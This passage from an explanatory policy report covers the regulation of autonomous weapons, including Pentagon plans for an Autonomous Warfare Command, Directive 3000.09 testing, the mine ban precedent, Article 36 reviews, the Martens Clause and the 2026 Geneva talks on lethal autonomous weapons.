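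West and his deputy issued a memo on 30 November that set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's first working capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They described the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheaper ones. Many of those machines will have human operators, so the command's growth alone will not show how many weapons fire without one.

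It is unclear how much the Pentagon needs from Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires legislation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require new legislation. West planned to consult Congress by the end of December, and wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if no legislation passed.

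The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would authorise a similar command, with its own budget, career fields and authority to run operational tests. In the autumn only the Senate text contained this provision, and nobody knew whether the final act would include it. The testing authority deserves more attention than the new name because testers inside the command, though they would know the weapons and could work quickly, would answer to a commander whose job is to get those weapons to the troops.

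### Which rules could check the life-saving claim

The table compares what each rule would reveal before troops use a weapon.

| Rule | Evidence before fielding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Realistic test results and an assessment of risks to non-targets | No human baseline, and defensive guns are exempt |
| The Directive's testing duties | Failures of all autonomous weapons, exempt ones included | No human baseline |
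| January 2026 memo | Measures of speed, use and "mission impact" | No required count of wrongful engagements |
| Anthropic's ban | None, though it delays one use until tests improve | Covers one company's models |
| Senate committee's command | Operational tests | The testers work for the user |

The Directive comes closest, because its reviewers already have to consider risks to people who are not targets and can refuse a weapon whose tests do not satisfy them. They could ask for a human baseline under its current wording. For a drone that searches for tanks, for example, testers could run the software silently beside human crews, as described earlier, and give the reviewers both error rates. The comparison matters less for a ship's gun, because nobody claims that a sailor would sort the missiles better in the same few seconds. It would be more useful to measure how often the gun would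 fire at a friendly aircraft.

Nothing requires the reviewers to ask. The independent testing office that would normally press them has lost most of its staff, and the January memo rewards programmes for deploying quickly. The Pentagon could also keep the results secret for sound military reasons. If an official then said publicly that the weapon saves lives, the claim might be true, but outsiders could not check it.

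## International law and the treaty talks

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Defense Department. To restrain other armies, governments need a treaty. Most of them have already joined one that bans anti-personnel mines, the oldest weapon that fires without a human trigger.

### The mine ban

A soldier decides where to lay a mine, but whoever steps on it, soldier or child, sets it off, perhaps decades later. By the 1990s, mines left over from past wars were killing and maiming thousands of people a year, most of them civilians.

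The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". In effect, it requires a human operator to fire this type of weapon. A Claymore, which sprays steel balls across a path, is legal under the treaty if a watching soldier fires it, but illegal if the soldier rigs it to a tripwire.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Its main argument has been that its newer mines destroy themselves after a few hours or days, and that their batteries run down if this fails. In 2020 a Pentagon official put the chance of such a mine remaining active after its set period at 6 in a million. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, but Congress's auditors later reported that a contractor clearing one part of Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 that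 had not destroyed themselves. Most of these probably had dead batteries, but the people clearing them had to treat every one as live.

A perfect timer that limits a mine's active life to 15 days instead of 20 years protects nearly everyone who would have come along later, but a child who steps on the mine during those 15 days is no safer.

Members of the CCW accepted part of the American argument in 1996, when they amended the treaty's rules on mines. For anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery, no more than 1 in 10 may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. So governments have once agreed on a maximum failure rate for a weapon without a human trigger. Testing about 3,000 mines without a failure would be enough to check the stricter limit, but a timer is much easier to test than software that has to recognise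 a fighter.

Many governments thought these rules too weak. Canada invited them to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, so no single country could block it, and they had a treaty within 14 months. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and the other governments refused.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. They argued that their armies might need mines to slow an invasion. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although its terms bar a member at war from leaving until the war ends. These governments had kept the ban for years and gave it up when they felt threatened, which is a bad sign for any treaty that would require them to give up autonomous weapons.

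Supporters of autonomous weapons can draw a different lesson from mines. If the problem with a mine is that it can't identify its target, a weapon that can is better. Border guns that fired only at armoured vehicles would endanger fewer civilians on foot than anti-personnel mines would.

That is true, but a mine is an easy weapon to improve on. Most armies have already promised not to use mines, so they should compare the new weapon with one fired by a soldier. An army can also map and fence a minefield, whereas a drone that searches for people brings the danger to them. And to do the mine's original job of stopping people on foot, the new weapon would have to distinguish soldiers from hikers, which is much harder than recognising a tank.

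### Weapons reviews and the Martens Clause

Even without a new treaty, armies have to respect the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Government lawyers study the design, the intended use and the test results, and can attach conditions to their approval. For example, they might approve a gun for use against missiles on the open sea but not beside an airport.

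Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, each government reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The reviewers decide whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully, which they can do without comparing its performance with a human's. Some military powers, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

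Software makes reviews harder. If engineers retrain a drone's classifier every month, the drone that flies in June runs different software from the one the lawyers approved in January. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked governments to repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The group left this out of its final report in September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the American delegation said that the experts needed more time to decide when and how to review modifications, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

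Opponents of the weapons also rely on the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause still protects civilians and fighters under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The December draft repeated the clause almost word for word.

Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons fail both standards in the Martens Clause, humanity and public conscience, because machines lack compassion and so many people object to them. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, answers that the clause is a safeguard for gaps in the law, and that treaties and custom now leave few gaps. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military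 technology, but did not find nuclear weapons illegal in every case. The court therefore seems unlikely to outlaw autonomous weapons based on the clause alone. Public conscience is also hard to establish when people's objections depend partly on how many mistakes they expect the weapons to make.

The clause may matter more in politics than in court. It makes it difficult for a government to argue that anything not forbidden by a treaty is allowed, and it gives campaigners a legal reason to bring public opinion into the talks.

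### Whether a ban could cost civilian lives

When Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, Schmitt replied that the group had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. International law forbids a weapon outright if nobody can aim it at a specific military target in any setting. A weapon too crude to use lawfully in a city might still be lawful against tanks in a desert or submarines in deep water, in which case the law would forbid only its unlawful uses. Schmitt thought a ban premature while nobody knew how the technology would develop, and warned that one could deprive commanders of weapons that would reduce harm to civilians.

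Like Arkin, Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, argued in 2014 that a machine has an advantage because it feels no hatred and doesn't fear for its life. He also argued that the law can work without a person at the trigger as long as the people who design, program and launch the weapon obey the law. But he took the proportionality objection very seriously. The value of a target depends on the commander's plans, which may change after the launch, and the machine would need some way to take those changes into account.

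Human Rights Watch answers that armies would not confine such weapons to the desert, because once a government has paid for them, a commander under pressure in a town will want to use them there. It also prefers a ban because everyone can understand a simple rule, and because there is a precedent. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The precedent is only partly helpful, because a blinding laser has one known effect, whereas "autonomous weapon" covers everything from a ship's gun to a swarm of drones.

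Some invented figures show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that under any rule, an army would carry out the same 100 attacks in open country and 100 in towns.

| Rule | Civilian deaths in open country | Civilian deaths in towns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons everywhere | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Full ban, so operators fire | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Autonomous weapons in open country only | 3 | 20 | 23 |

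Schmitt is right that the full ban leads to more deaths in this example, two more than under the more precise rule. But that advantage disappears if the army breaks the rule in just 10 of the 100 attacks in towns, because each violation adds 0.2 deaths on average. The choice between a ban and a limit therefore depends as much on how well armies would obey the limit as on how accurate the weapons are.

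The ban would lead to more deaths if the army fell back on artillery instead of guided weapons with operators, and fewer if it called off some of the attacks.

### What each proposal would permit

Human Rights Watch originally made the broadest proposal, a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Many campaigners have since narrowed their aim. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

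That is close to the International Committee of the Red Cross's proposal, which dates from 2021. The Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, and those designed or used to target people. For all others it wants four kinds of limit:

- targets that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles
- a restricted area, duration and number of engagements
- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
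- a person who supervises the weapon and can step in or switch it off in time

The Geneva draft of December 2025 used a more flexible standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It required humans to assess whether an attack would be legal and to be able to anticipate and control its effects. Users should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should deactivate or destroy itself, as the American mines do. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for example by learning while in use.

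The loosest option is non-binding guidance. CCW members adopted 11 such guiding principles in 2019, including that international humanitarian law applies in full and that humans remain responsible. Governments could add examples and good practice without accepting new legal duties.

Two weapons illustrate how these proposals would work. One is a ship's gun that fires at missiles in automatic mode, and the other is a drone that searches a town for fighters and attacks them without human approval.

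| Proposal | Ship's gun | Drone in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Banned, unless the treaty exempts it | Banned |
| Red Cross | Allowed, within limits | Banned |
| December 2025 draft | Allowed, under a responsible commander | Legal only if its users can anticipate and limit its effects |
| Non-binding guidance | Allowed | Left to each government's reading of existing law |

The gun shows why a full ban needs a careful definition. The Geneva definition is based on what a weapon can do, so it would probably cover the gun, and under a ban without an exemption the crew would have to approve each shot. The Red Cross's proposal would let the gun fire by itself because a missile is a military object and the crew can supervise the gun. Near a busy air route, the crew might have to switch to manual.

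The Red Cross would forbid the drone because it targets people and because civilians live in the town. If the drone made fewer mistakes than soldiers in that town, the prohibition would lead to more deaths. But nobody has produced the test results that would justify an exception.

Under the December draft, whether the drone is allowed depends on what counts as anticipating its effects. If its commander knows that about half of the people it attacks will be civilians, but not which ones, the drone would surely fail the test. A commander who expected only 5 percent to be civilians might argue that it passed. The draft also recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", and fighters are people, so on a literal reading it recommended against using the drone at all. However, the draft used the word "should", which leaves governments free to disagree.

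### The experts' report of September 2026

The experts began their last week of talks on 31 August with the draft still in dispute. On 3 September their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph about making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. The paragraph would have been the closest counterpart to the mine treaty's ban on production and stockpiling.

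The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report affirms that complying with the law of war requires "control and human judgment", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It also includes measures against bias and requires that people be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

At the preparatory meeting, Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the report had lost its language on reliability, predictability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct what a weapon did and why). Brazil added that the report no longer recognised the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The Red Cross said that bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people had been dropped despite broad support. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the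 last minute, but did not name them.

Delegations disagreed about what was in the report they had adopted. France and Spain thought it kept the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Cuba listed that approach among the things the report had dropped.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the report forbids the drone in the town as a type of weapon. Italy described control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", so a commander might claim to have exercised it by choosing the town and the target profile. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the report's adoption that it interpreted the references to control as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct human control. On that reading, the report does not require a specific human trigger.

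### What governments wanted, and the claim of saved lives

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, it also used the life-saving argument, claiming without figures that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can "significantly reduce the negative impact of their use".

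Even if Russia could prove this for some weapons, such as missile defences, that would be a reason to permit those weapons, but not to leave all autonomous weapons unregulated. The missing language on traceability also matters, because investigators need a record of what a weapon fired at to tell whether it kills fewer civilians. A government confident of the benefit would have good reason to want those records kept.

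The United States made the most detailed version of the argument in its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits. It did not repeat the argument in its September 2026 statement, where it asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based partly on The Guardian, says the United States did not support binding rules at the November conference.

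Israel had argued in earlier sessions that autonomy could help armies comply with the law. In September it mainly defended the CCW as the most appropriate forum for the discussion. It also stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of any later instrument, and said it was ready to keep talking.

Most other governments wanted to start negotiating. Ireland said that a majority of CCW members had called for this, through statements by the African group and by Brazil on behalf of 47 states. In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. The Red Cross insisted that the experts' task was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

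These governments rarely disputed Russia's claim that the weapons save lives directly. They focused instead on accountability, predictability and the need for human control, which matter whether or not the claim is true. This made it easier for them to agree with one another.

Singapore said it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a premature treaty without the states that build and operate these weapons would hardly be effective.

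### The vote and the November conference

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A year earlier, the Assembly had asked CCW members only to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The new wording was stronger, but such resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate.

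The vote also overstates how many governments would accept strict rules, since supporting talks with an undecided outcome commits a government to little. LB.ua reports that over 100 governments favoured a new treaty. Both figures are large majorities, but a single objection can block a decision in the CCW.

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November, after overnight talks. Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. They did not get a mandate to open those negotiations. Advocacy groups blamed Russia above all for obstruction, and accused the United States of helping to block stronger language.

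Instead the conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. According to A News, they may draft its text and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Their previous mandate only allowed them to formulate elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts can now draft a treaty but any government can still block its adoption.

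States that lose patience could negotiate a separate treaty while staying in the CCW, as the supporters of the mine ban did. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty would almost certainly lack Russia, the United States and Israel, at least at first, but it might still influence them. The United States never joined the mine ban but has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, while Russia has used them freely.

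Cheating would also be harder to detect under such a treaty than under the mine ban. An inspector can usually recognise an anti-personnel mine by looking at it. A drone that waits for an operator's command before firing may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly turn the first into the second.
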